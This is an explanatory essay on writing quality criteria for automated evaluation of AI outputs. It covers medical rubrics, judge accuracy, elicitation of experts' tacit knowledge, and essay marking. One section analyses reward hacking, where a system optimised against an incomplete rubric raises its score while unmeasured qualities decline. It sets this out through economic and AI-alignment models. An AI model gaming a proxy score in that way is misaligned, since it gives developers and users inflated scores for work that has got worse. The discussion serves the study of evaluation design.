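# Writing down quality criteria for automated evaluation

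## What written criteria do in automated evaluation

Automated evaluation means scoring work by machine against written standards. The work is usually the output of an AI system, and the scorer is usually a large language model. Developers use the scores to compare systems, notice when an update has made a product worse, and train new models. When a task has a checkable result, as in arithmetic and much of programming, a short program can score it. A letter, a summary or a piece of medical advice has no such result, so someone has to state what a good one contains.

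That statement usually takes the form of a rubric, which is a set of criteria for a task, usually with weights, that together yield a score. Each criterion is a single requirement that a piece of work can meet or fail. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs". It adds four properties: the criteria are written in natural language, have explicit relations to one another, divide into independent units, and allow different evaluators to repeat the check. These properties concern only the rubric's form, so a rubric can have all four and still omit most of what matters about the work.

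### Five criteria for one patient's question

Suppose a patient writes to a health chatbot. She has had vomiting and diarrhoea since last night, two people from the same family party have it too, and she has some antibiotics left over from last year. Should she take them? An experienced doctor would recognise a good reply at a glance. To have a machine grade a thousand replies, the doctor has to write something like this:

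| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names a stomach virus, probably norovirus, as the likely cause | +4 |
| Advises small, frequent sips of fluid | +6 |
| Lists warning signs that call for a doctor, such as blood in the stool or confusion | +7 |
| Advises staying home and not cooking for others until two days after the symptoms stop | +3 |
| Recommends taking the leftover antibiotics | −8 |

The rubric is invented, but it resembles real ones. The medical benchmark *LiveMedBench* (2026) includes a yes-or-no criterion on whether the model identifies norovirus as the likely cause, and another that penalises antibiotics for a viral infection. The weights follow a scale in *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a project on training medical models, where −10 to −8 marks potentially life-threatening errors such as the wrong medication and +4 to +7 marks excellent communication or clinical reasoning. Even choosing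 the weights takes judgement. Antibiotics for a virus are the wrong medication, but they are seldom fatal, so another doctor might well have chosen −5.

A judge, which can be a person or a model, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion (some papers say "verifier" or "grader"). *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for this kind of scoring, sends the judge each criterion in a separate request, because a judge that marks several qualities together tends to conflate them. A common scoring method then adds up the weights of the criteria that the reply meets and divides by the total of the positive weights, here 20. A reply that gets everything right except the warning signs scores 13/20, or 65%. A reply that meets all four positive criteria but also recommends the antibiotics scores 12/20, or 60%. Many doctors would not consider those two replies nearly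 equal, and the formula has other faults.

The procedure can grade more answers than a panel of doctors could. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 answers to health questions from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. It used 41,180 criteria, a median of 12 per answer, and sent each criterion to the model GPT-4.1 in a separate request. The questions and the physicians' criteria came from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025.

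### Setting the standard, judging, and running the loop

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, studied Hyperscribe, software that turns the recording of a consultation into entries in the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians worked on 823 cases. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different configurations of the software, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. A language model used the rubric to score those two notes three times each. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

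The clinicians produced 5,797 rubrics, and 3,060 passed. In almost half the cases, then, the model applied a rubric and did not reproduce the choice its author had just made. Some of these failures may be drafts that a clinician later repaired. In others, the clinician may have left out what decided the choice, the model may have misapplied a criterion, or the two notes may have been too alike (one reviewer complained of looking for "a distinction without meaningful difference"). The count does not separate these causes. The clinicians said the hardest things to turn into criteria were the documentation of treatment plans, the attribution of remarks to the right speaker, and the patient's emotions.

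Automated evaluation against written criteria involves three jobs. Setting the standard means deciding what counts as good and writing it down. It includes elicitation, which is any procedure for getting practitioners to put into words the standards they apply tacitly. Judging means deciding whether an output meets a criterion. Running the optimisation loop means changing the system, scoring it again, keeping the change if the score improves, and repeating. In the Hyperscribe project, clinicians set the standard, a language model judged, and engineers at Canvas Medical, which makes the software and paid for the study, took the software through seven versions. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%. Nearly all of the gain came in one step, when the team switched to newer underlying models.

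People confuse these jobs because a failure in any of them can give a poor answer a high score. In the example of the patient's question, if the judge accepts "see a doctor if you feel worse" as a list of warning signs, the judging is at fault. If a reply earns full marks but no frightened layperson could follow its language, the rubric lacks a criterion. If the chatbot now attaches the same warning signs to every reply, including one about a sprained ankle, the loop has pushed a sound criterion past the point where it was useful.

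### Which job is hardest

Many people who build evaluations hold that setting the standard is the hard part. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence for this view. It tests how often a model judge picks the answer people preferred, using 1,147 instructions with two answers each. The judge worked with no written criteria, with criteria it had first written itself, or with criteria that human annotators had derived from the instruction without seeing the answers. Judges without criteria were right about 40 to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Those that wrote their own were right about 58% of the time. The paper reports a 27% gap in accuracy between model-written and human criteria, in favor of the human ones. The models and prompts stayed fixed, so the gap comes from the criteria.

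A rival view is that judging is just as hard. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 single criteria, each with one response to check. On the hard portion, GPT-4o scored 56%, where guessing would give 50%, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 85%. However, that portion contains only cases on which four judge models had kept disagreeing, and the reference answers came from two further model verdicts, one of them o3's, so o3's score partly reflects agreement with its own verdicts. On the easier portion the better models reached about 90%, and all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Still, ordinary medical criteria are hard to judge too. In a check for *Does the Citation Matter?*, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians' verdicts on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

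Some of the difficulty in judging comes from how the criteria are written. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge reports from AI research tools, the models disagreed on about 28% of verdicts about critical analysis, but only 14 to 15% of those about enumeration or depth. "Lists two warning signs" is easier to mark than "reassures the patient without playing down the danger". A judge may struggle with the second because the criterion doesn't fully define what would meet it.

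Another rival claim is that models can supply the criteria. Shah and colleagues put the cost at $29.50 for a clinician's rubric and two cents for a model's. They also compared how the rubrics ranked ten notes per case, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For the early versions of Hyperscribe, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.47 to 0.57) better than with the model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other (0.38 to 0.43), and the model's agreed with them as well or better (0.42 to 0.46). Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to improvement in the model's rubrics. That is hard to accept, since the model wrote one set of 823 rubrics, one per case, and only the notes changed between versions. Most notes had become good, so the clinicians' rubrics had less to separate them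 by.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more rigorously in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They took replies to 105 HealthBench questions and had a model edit each one just enough to pass every criterion in a machine-written rubric. They then counted how many of the physicians' criteria that the original reply had failed were met by the edited one. The edited replies met 11% of these criteria when Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote the rubrics, and a share statistically indistinguishable from zero when two smaller models wrote them. But replies edited to fail the machine-written rubric lost 55 to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had met before. Such rubrics can apparently help detect when answers get worse, but they are weak targets for improvement.

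The transfer was also poor in the other direction, though. Replies that met all the physicians' criteria improved little when scored on the machine-written criteria. This shows that the two sets of criteria reward different additions to a decent answer. The experiment treats the physicians' list as the right one, which is reasonable in medicine but still an assumption.

Written criteria may be unnecessary, since a judge could give a holistic judgement, meaning an overall verdict without separate scores. The near-chance results in *RubricBench* are evidence against this, but weaker evidence than they seem, because Zhang and colleagues chose many of their pairs for having a worse answer that was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. The Hyperscribe team also relied on holistic judgement when a clinician's rubric contradicted the clinician's own choice of best and worst note. They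 discarded the rubric and kept the choice.

### Why optimisation erodes what the rubric leaves out

Every real rubric has unstated criteria, which are qualities that matter to the practitioner but that the rubric doesn't measure. Omitting them may do little harm when ranking a batch of existing answers, since answers that are strong on the stated qualities are often decent on the others. The omission matters more once somebody optimises for the rubric's score, which is then a proxy score for the quality actually wanted. Optimisation can raise the proxy score while that quality stays the same or falls, which is called reward hacking even when no cheating is involved.

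Suppose a writer has ten hours to divide between two aspects of a piece of work, with *a* hours going to the first and *b* to the second. True quality is √*a* + √*b*, so the two aspects matter equally and each extra hour on either one adds less than the hour before. The score is √*a*, so it depends only on the first aspect.

| Hours on a | Hours on b | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
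| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The best split is five hours each on a and b. Anyone who works for the score alone will keep moving hours from b to a until b has none, which raises the score by 41% and lowers quality by 29%. Moving the first hour raises the score by nearly a tenth and lowers quality by only half a percent, because at the best split an hour adds the same quality on either side. Moving the last hour lowers quality by more than moving the first four combined. In this example, optimising against an incomplete score therefore does little harm at first but serious harm when taken far. Researchers have since measured reward hacking in models trained against medical and science rubrics.

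Economists have studied this problem in the context of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, open with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill whatever the tests covered. Their first proposition concerns a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not whether the builder is careful or courteous. The best linear contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, because even a small bonus would lead the builder to put all his attention into finishing on time.

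The result depends on strong assumptions. The unmeasured part has to be essential, so that a job done with no care is worth nothing to the owner. The burden on the builder has to depend only on the total attention given, however it is divided. And the builder must be willing to do a fair amount of work for flat pay, dividing it as the owner asks. The ten-hour example meets only some of these assumptions, because work with no hours on b still has a quality of 3.16. If quality were √a multiplied by √b, the last row of the table would show zero and the proposition would apply.

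Bonuses can be the right choice when the assumptions fail. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, rewarding the first encourages both. If an employer can separate the tasks, it can give the measurable ones to a worker with strong incentives and the rest to a worker on a fixed wage. For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to read the score but never train on it. That works only to the extent that the system already does decent work without such training.

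*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI designer to someone drafting a contract. Both have to turn intended goals into something that can be implemented, and there are limits to how well either can do it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the pay model to AI. In their version, a system responds partly to the score and partly to the designer's real aims, which it has absorbed to some degree. Any quality outside the evaluation then gets less effort than it should. If the score and the real aims had equal weight in the ten-hour example, the writer would maximise √a + ½√b by spending eight hours on a and two on b, for a quality of 4.24.

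Wang and Huang prove that the distortion is inevitable under their assumptions, but their proof puts no lower limit on its size. A system that had mostly absorbed the designer's aims would stop near six and four, where the loss hardly matters. They also say that the effect weakens when neglected qualities improve as a by-product of measured ones, and disappears when the evaluation covers everything or the system does not respond to it. They seem mistaken in arguing that a holistic judge would not help because a single overall score gives only one dimension of feedback. True quality in their model is also a single number, and a system that maximised it would do exactly what the designer wants. The distortion comes from qualities that do not affect the score, however many numbers the score contains.

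Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values many attributes of the world and a machine that pursues a fixed objective that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, as b ends at zero hours. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The ten-hour example fails the last condition because hours cannot go below zero, so quality never drops under 3.16.

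They also show why an incomplete objective can look excellent at first. If it covers the attributes that matter most at the starting point, and the machine wastes nothing, early gains in the proxy are real gains in quality. If the example starts at three hours on a and seven on b, where quality is 4.38, raising the score improves the work until the hours reach five and five. After that, raising the score no longer improves the work, but the score doesn't show the change.

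Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to hold the attributes missing from the objective constant while the machine works, which they admit is difficult when nobody has a list of them. The other is to revise the objective regularly so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only if the machine acts slowly compared with the pace of revision, and only until the leading attributes matter equally. Each revision also needs a person who can see which neglected attribute has become most urgent.

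## Surgeons describing an operation: what experts leave out

Adding a neglected quality to a rubric requires putting it into words, but people often know how to do something without being able to say how. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example of picking out a friend's face among thousands of strangers, which people can do but usually can't explain.

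Polanyi added that police had begun giving witnesses a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness of someone they could not have described. A different question may therefore bring out knowledge that the first one didn't. But Polanyi thought some of this knowledge stayed tacit, because the witness still couldn't say how they matched a remembered nose to a picture.

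An expert may be able to state a tacit standard if asked a better question, in which case writing it down takes time. If no question brings it out, it can't go into a rubric at all.

### What surgeons say while they teach

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) measured how much expert surgeons leave out when they explain a procedure. They filmed three colorectal surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, while each performed a colonoscopy in front of a junior resident. They asked the surgeons to think aloud as thoroughly as possible. They then interviewed the surgeons in detail and used the interviews to list 26 essential steps and, separately, the decisions a surgeon has to make, such as whether the bowel is clean enough to go on. They checked what each surgeon had said on film against the two lists.

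| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The middle column counts a step only if the surgeon said both what to do and how to do it. The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The percentages fit 16, which would mean that the surgeons described seven, four and six decisions.

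In a later study of the same kind, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. The researchers recruited three other surgeons to help build the reference list. The teachers left out 51% of the action steps on average (14 of 27) and 73% of the decisions (3.6 of 5). They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. The list had only five decisions, so if each teacher had mentioned one more, the share of decisions left out would have fallen by 20 points.

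Both studies recorded teaching, whereas Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, tested how well surgeons described a procedure from memory. They asked ten trauma surgeons how to place an emergency shunt, a temporary tube, in the femoral artery. Four described it unaided, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, went through a structured interview. The nine surgeons who weren't interviewed left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate, but because only one surgeon was interviewed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from that surgeon's skill at explaining.

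In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark state as a general rule that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. The three surgical studies fit this rule, but they cover only fifteen surgeons who described an operation unaided, and all three come from one circle of researchers around the University of Southern California. The finding that experts omit decisions is therefore more reliable than the 70% figure.

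Experts in the cricothyrotomy study and all three colonoscopy teachers were less likely to describe decisions than to mention steps. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice, arguing that experts who have repeated a skill for years perform it without conscious attention and lose access to the choices they make.

### Getting the missing steps back

The structured interviews in these studies are a form of cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for drawing out the decisions and cues behind what an expert visibly does. It usually starts with free description, in which the expert describes the task from beginning to end. This step takes little more than the expert's own time. In the cricothyrotomy study, free description yielded 20 of the 46 items on the reference list (44%). Clark and colleagues found that surgeons who made heavy use of the instruments as props gave fuller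 accounts of the steps.

Next the interviewer goes back over the account and asks about each step. If a surgeon has said, "Then I advance the scope," the interviewer asks how the surgeon knew it was safe to keep pushing, what else they could have done, and what a beginner would get wrong at that point. Such questions raised the yield to 66%, recovering 11 of the 26 missing items. They also take a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues put the usual effort at 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise, and their own analysis took about 30 hours. The clinicians' rubrics for Hyperscribe cost $29.50 each, which is too little to have paid for much questioning of this kind.

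Even after the questions, the average surgeon's account still left out a third of the list, which is why analysts combine accounts from several experts. Sullivan and colleagues report that two to five experts are enough in other fields, but that nobody knows the number for surgery. When one surgeon mentions a step and another doesn't, the second may have forgotten it or may do that part differently. An analyst who merges the accounts without asking which is true can end up with a procedure that no surgeon follows.

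The last step is review. In the shunt study, an eleventh surgeon, a vascular specialist, approved the finished account. A reviewer can catch the analyst's misunderstandings in an afternoon, but one with the same training as the original experts may well miss what they left out.

The recovered material seems useful. In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe say that teaching based on cognitive task analysis consistently works better than experts' unaided explanations. They add that earlier comparisons changed the design of the lessons as well as the content, so some of the benefit may have come from better design.

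### Stated weights and inferred weights

An expert can also list the right considerations but misjudge how much each one counts. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s by comparing the weights people state with weights computed from their decisions.

In an invented example, a doctor rates from 0 to 100 how likely she would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of eight patients. She is then asked to divide 100 points among the three things she knew about them, and she gives 40 to high cholesterol, 30 to family history and 30 to smoking.

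| High cholesterol | Family history | Smoker | Her rating | Score from her stated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 10 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 15 | 30 |
| no | yes | no | 20 | 30 |
| no | yes | yes | 35 | 60 |
| yes | no | no | 70 | 40 |
| yes | no | yes | 75 | 70 |
| yes | yes | no | 90 | 70 |
| yes | yes | yes | 85 | 100 |

In the usual model, described in *Determinants of linear judgment*, each rating is a weighted sum of the cues plus an error. Regression finds the weights that minimize the squared errors. Here every combination of cues occurs once, so each cue's weight is the average rating with the cue minus the average without it. Patients with high cholesterol average 80 and the rest 20, a difference of 60. The difference is 15 for family history and 5 for smoking. Scaled to total 100, the inferred weights are 75, 19 and 6.

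A rubric built from her stated weights would score the smoker with a family history at 60 and the patient with only high cholesterol at 40, but she rated them 35 and 70.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that people overstate the importance of minor cues and underestimate how much a few major ones influence their judgements. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), Harries reviewed the later work and found that stated weights consistently predicted people's judgements less well than regression weights, even on new cases. Across the studies, models built from stated weights explained on average between 34 and 76% of the variation in judgements. Some individuals, however, knew their own weights well.

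Harries also compared stated and inferred policies among British general practitioners, who made decisions about hypothetical patients described by 12 or 13 cues. About four cues influenced the average doctor. The doctors' stated policies agreed with one another more than the policies inferred from their decisions did, so a panel of experts could agree on a rubric and still decide cases differently. The stated policies also resembled the information doctors chose to look at more than the information that influenced their decisions. A person writing a rubric could easily confuse the two as well, and some expert rubrics for AI systems do contain misjudged weights.

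Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that this research compares two reconstructions, one statistical and one elicited, and that either could be wrong. For example, a doctor might count smoking only when cholesterol is high, which a weighted sum can't represent. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* gives this some support, because it reports that the two kinds of weights led to very similar predictions for people whose stated policies were essentially linear. Another reply to the research is that people know their weights but report them badly. Reilly and Doherty (1989, 1992) found that many people could recognise their own policy in a display of several people's.

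Harries tested both explanations on the doctors and rejected them. The results instead supported the idea that doctors partly describe an ideal way of deciding. If so, the mismatch doesn't show which weights belong in a rubric. The invented doctor, shown her weights of 75, 19 and 6, might conclude that she had been neglecting smoking and that her ratings were wrong. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) report that people learn a complex judgement task much better from seeing their own weights than from being told the right answers. They also note that a regression model can be useful without matching how the judge thinks.

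### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned with if-then rules taken from specialists, met these difficulties in the 1970s. MYCIN, developed at Stanford to advise on bacterial infections, had several hundred rules. Someone had to interview the specialists and turn their answers into rules. This was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, identified it in 1977 as the field's bottleneck, and it became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

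The builders learned not to rely on a specialist's first account. They wrote some rules, ran the program on cases and showed the specialist its mistakes. Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS, a companion program for MYCIN that let a doctor who disagreed with a conclusion trace the rules behind it, then correct one or add another. Seeing a wrong answer often led a specialist to state a rule that had not come up in an interview, much as developers discover new criteria while grading model outputs.

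In a narrow field, careful elicitation got enough of the experts' knowledge into writing for MYCIN to match them on a small test. Yu and colleagues (1979) asked eight specialists to assess treatment recommendations for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had made them. The specialists accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from each of five Stanford faculty members.

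### Unmentioned or impossible to state

Some of what the surgical figures count as omitted was probably too obvious to mention. The colonoscopy list begins with obtaining informed consent, checking the equipment and medicating the patient, which any surgeon could name if asked. Sullivan and colleagues asked the surgeons afterwards for anything they had left out, partly to rule out deliberate omissions, but the published percentages are based only on the films.

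More fundamentally, an item could get onto a reference list only if some surgeon had stated it. The studies therefore miss knowledge that nobody can state, and measure only what one expert leaves out but another expert, or the same one under questioning, can say. In *Physician Cognitive Processes During Trauma Resuscitations* (White, 2018), trauma team leaders watched recordings of their own eye movements and said that this uncovered thinking they had not been conscious of, which adds to the evidence that the right prompt helps.

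Still, listing a decision doesn't explain how to make it. One entry on the colonoscopy list is to determine how much one can push without causing harm. The interviews also produced a longer document with the options at each decision, but a resident who has read that the limit matters may still have to learn by feel where it is. What the resident learns that way is closer to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

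A rubric also doesn't need to describe the work in full. An assessor can check that the scope reached the end of the colon without being able to steer it there, so writing criteria may be easier than the surgical figures suggest. However, the decision list ends with "Identify a successful scope" and doesn't define success. The regression studies do concern judgement, but the researchers gave the judges a fixed set of cues, so they could find a wrong weight but not a missing criterion.

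Surgeons have adapted cognitive task analysis to assessment. In the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from a European and an American surgical society, interviewers take experts through an operation step by step and ask for examples of good and bad performance and for errors they have seen. The framework typically calls for more than 15 experts and allows three to six months for the interviews and their analysis.

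## Marking essays: written criteria or direct comparison

Unlike surgeons, who can eventually compare their standards with what happens to patients, teachers who mark essays have no outcome to check theirs against. They have still been writing their standards down for about a century. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, traces the practice to 1920, when the psychologist Cyril Burt proposed marking schoolchildren's compositions against separate criteria to get markers to agree. Universities mostly relied on holistic judgement until the mid-1990s, then moved steadily towards scoring each criterion and combining the scores, which educators call analytic grading.

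### Why markers adopted rubrics

Markers who work without a rubric disagree widely. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade open-text legal answers, gives two examples. In 1968, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean that grades differed only because the essays did. Averaging all 17 professors' grades raised the reliability to 0.96, because individual errors largely cancelled out, but few universities could pay 17 people to read every essay. In Germany, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts from a mock law exam, using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

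Rubrics bring markers' grades closer together. In another German mock exam, the grades spanned 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. According to Nagl, rubrics raise agreement most when they fit the specific task and come with sample answers or training for the markers. Even then, some markers are harsher than others, and two markers can read the same criterion differently.

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, estimated in *Marking consistency metrics* (2018) how likely candidates are to receive the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would give them. The probability was 0.96 for a mathematics qualification but 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The measure is strict because it counts only one grade as correct, even where examiners could defend another.

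The other main argument for written criteria is fairness to students. Sadler sets out this case before going on to criticise rubrics. Students who know the criteria in advance can shape their work to meet them. Markers use the same template for everyone and judge each essay against a fixed standard rather than against the rest of the class. Students can see how the marker reached the grade, and teachers can give feedback sooner.

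### Merit that no criterion names

Suppose a history teacher sets an essay on whether the Treaty of Versailles caused the Second World War, and gives up to 25 marks each for argument, evidence, structure and language. Owen writes a competent essay and gets 18 for each, a total of 72. The teacher thinks Maya's essay is the best of the year. It is untidy, but she shows that the question rests on a mistake about what the treaty's drafters could have known. She gets 23 for argument, 17 for evidence, 12 for structure and 14 for language, a total of 66.

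Sadler argues that experienced markers often find that a piece they think is brilliant doesn't excel on every criterion, or that one that does well on every criterion seems mediocre as a whole. Sometimes the marker can't explain the discrepancy, and sometimes the marker knows exactly which quality caused it, but that quality isn't on the list of criteria.

The teacher could keep the 66 or openly reward Maya for questioning the premise, which would break the promise to judge everyone on the published criteria. Sadler reports that markers commonly adjust the criterion scores instead, until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. Some start from an overall mark and divide it among the criteria. This matters for automated evaluation because developers often test a model judge against human scores on single criteria. If those scores came from an overall verdict, they are poor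 evidence of how well the work meets each criterion.

Sadler's main explanation is that any list of criteria is a small sample of the qualities that can matter. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he collected more than 50 from such lists and the collection was still incomplete. He thinks adding criteria doesn't solve the problem, because the more finely a marker divides the work, the harder it is to account for how the parts fit together. Some qualities also can't be listed because they are tacit in Polanyi's sense. He calls the result indeterminacy, meaning that a fixed set of criteria and a rule for combining them can't always produce the right grade, however clear the wording.

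He also proposes a demanding test of whether a set of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or create an outstanding work that fails to excel on all of them, or a work that is strong on all of them but not good. Teachers seldom search for the second kind of work, whereas an optimisation loop is in effect always searching for it.

### How strong is the objection?

*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) examined 27 publications that criticise rubrics and found that, with few exceptions, their evidence was "neither direct nor strong". Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many also assumed that teachers use rubrics only for final grades, although teachers often use them to help students improve a draft. The complaint about evidence applies to Sadler, who developed his observations in conversations with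 academics and doesn't say how often the mismatches occur. But his argument that a short list must omit something doesn't depend on how often the omission changes a grade.

A more awkward reply is that the overall impression may be wrong. Maya's essay may have seemed brilliant because the teacher had just read ten dull ones, or because the teacher likes Maya. Sadler accepts that holistic marking suffers from order effects, personal bias, fatigue and drifting severity, though he expects criterion scores to suffer from some of these too. He also concedes that the faults of preset criteria don't by themselves justify holistic marking. There is no standard outside human judgement to check the grades against, so a mismatch shows that at least one method went wrong but doesn't show which one.

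A rubric can also include points for unforeseen qualities. Nagl suggests reserving a limited share, perhaps a tenth, for qualities such as an unexpected but sound solution, and requiring markers to give a written reason for awarding these points. Maya could then gain up to ten marks and overtake Owen, and another marker could check the reason. Awarding these points still relies on a judgement that the criteria don't define, so the reserve limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

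Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* suggests that the methods may usually give similar results. It compared three ways of ranking extended exam answers: marking them with a mark scheme, comparing them in pairs, and placing several in order. The three rankings were very similar. This is reassuring for ordinary answers, but a few unusual ones could move several places without much effect on the overall similarity. The agreement would also be weaker evidence if the markers had formed an overall impression first and chosen marks to fit it.

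### Lecturers' standards for good writing

Real rubrics are often much worse than the best possible list of criteria. McGrath and Donaghue (2025), in *Tacit Knowledge and a Mysterious Code*, studied how lecturers at a British university put their expectations of academic writing into rubrics. They wrote to 118 course leaders and received 50 rubrics. Only 19 had a separate criterion for writing, even though earlier research had found that writing quality influences markers. In the other 31, writing may therefore have affected grades as an unstated criterion.

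The lecturers who did include writing often described its levels badly. In one postgraduate rubric, where use of literature was worth 20% of the grade, students had to reconcile contradictions in the literature to earn 60 to 69. To earn 70 or more, they had to engage with it "in depth", which is vaguer and arguably easier. Another rubric required work in the 50 to 59 band to integrate its sources into an argument, but its descriptions of higher bands mentioned only the selection of sources. Elsewhere the wording moved from "logical and coherent" to "clear and appropriate", and a marker would struggle to tell which described the better essay. Some rubrics awarded up to a fifth of the marks for formatting references correctly, which software can do.

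McGrath and Donaghue attribute much of this to tacit knowledge. Most lecturers learned to write by reading and taking part in their discipline, without formal teaching, so they may not know what they expect or have the vocabulary to describe it. This is plausible, but McGrath and Donaghue studied only documents and didn't interview the lecturers, who may have known what they wanted and drafted the grid in a hurry. They also blame the format, which requires lecturers to invent a distinction for every ten marks.

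McGrath and Donaghue propose that a course team take an assignment that earned a good mark, read it without looking at the rubric, and write down what is good about the writing. The team then compares that description with the existing criterion. They haven't yet tested whether this produces better rubrics. The clinicians who wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe also began with actual examples.

### Comparative judgement

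Markers can also work without written criteria. In comparative judgement, a marker reads two pieces and says only which is better. Many markers do this for many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each piece. The main advantage over marks, as Whitehouse and Pollitt explain in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, is that a severe marker and a lenient one may give the same two essays very different marks yet still agree on which is better. Markers can also take into account a quality that nobody thought to list, but bad handwriting can influence their choices too.

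The usual model is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each essay a positive number, its strength. If essay A has strength *a* and essay B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so an analyst can fix any one of them at 1.

Suppose markers compare essay A with essay B 15 times and prefer A 10 times, and compare B with C 15 times and prefer B 10 times. If C's strength is set at 1, B's must be 2, because B wins two thirds of the time and 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. By the same reasoning, A's strength must be 4. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 4/(4 + 1) of the time, or 12 times in 15, even though nobody has compared them. Markers of 100 essays therefore don't need to judge all 4,950 possible pairs.

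If the markers do compare A with C and prefer A only nine times, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Here those strengths are about 2.08 for A, 1.44 for B and 1 for C.

| Pair | Wins for the first essay | Wins the fitted strengths predict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 of 15 | 8.9 |
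| B and C | 10 of 15 | 8.9 |
| A and C | 9 of 15 | 10.1 |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. A larger, repeated mismatch would suggest that the essays don't lie on a single scale, perhaps because markers noticed C's originality only when they read it beside the more conventional A. The formula always produces a ranking, even when the markers valued different things in different pairs.

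### The dispute over reliability

Researchers often report scale separation reliability, which *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* explains as the proportion of "true" variance in the estimated scores. An analyst subtracts the variance due to estimation error from the total variance of the scores, then divides the result by the total variance. If the total variance is 2.0 and the average error variance is 0.4, the reliability is 1.6/2.0, or 0.80.

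Adaptive versions of the method choose each new pair based on earlier results, usually matching essays that seem close in quality. Comparing near equals gives more information than comparing essays with an obvious winner, so adaptive pairing should give the same precision with fewer judgements. Early studies reported very high reliabilities, but Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment concluded from simulations in 2015 that adaptive pairing had inflated them.

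Suppose eight essays are equally good and markers choose between them by tossing a coin. Four essays win the first round, and the adaptive procedure then matches winners with winners and losers with losers. An essay that wins again has beaten another winner, so the model raises its score more than it would for beating an essay picked at random. The scores of essays that keep losing to other losers fall in the same way. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula treats much of that spread as real differences in quality.

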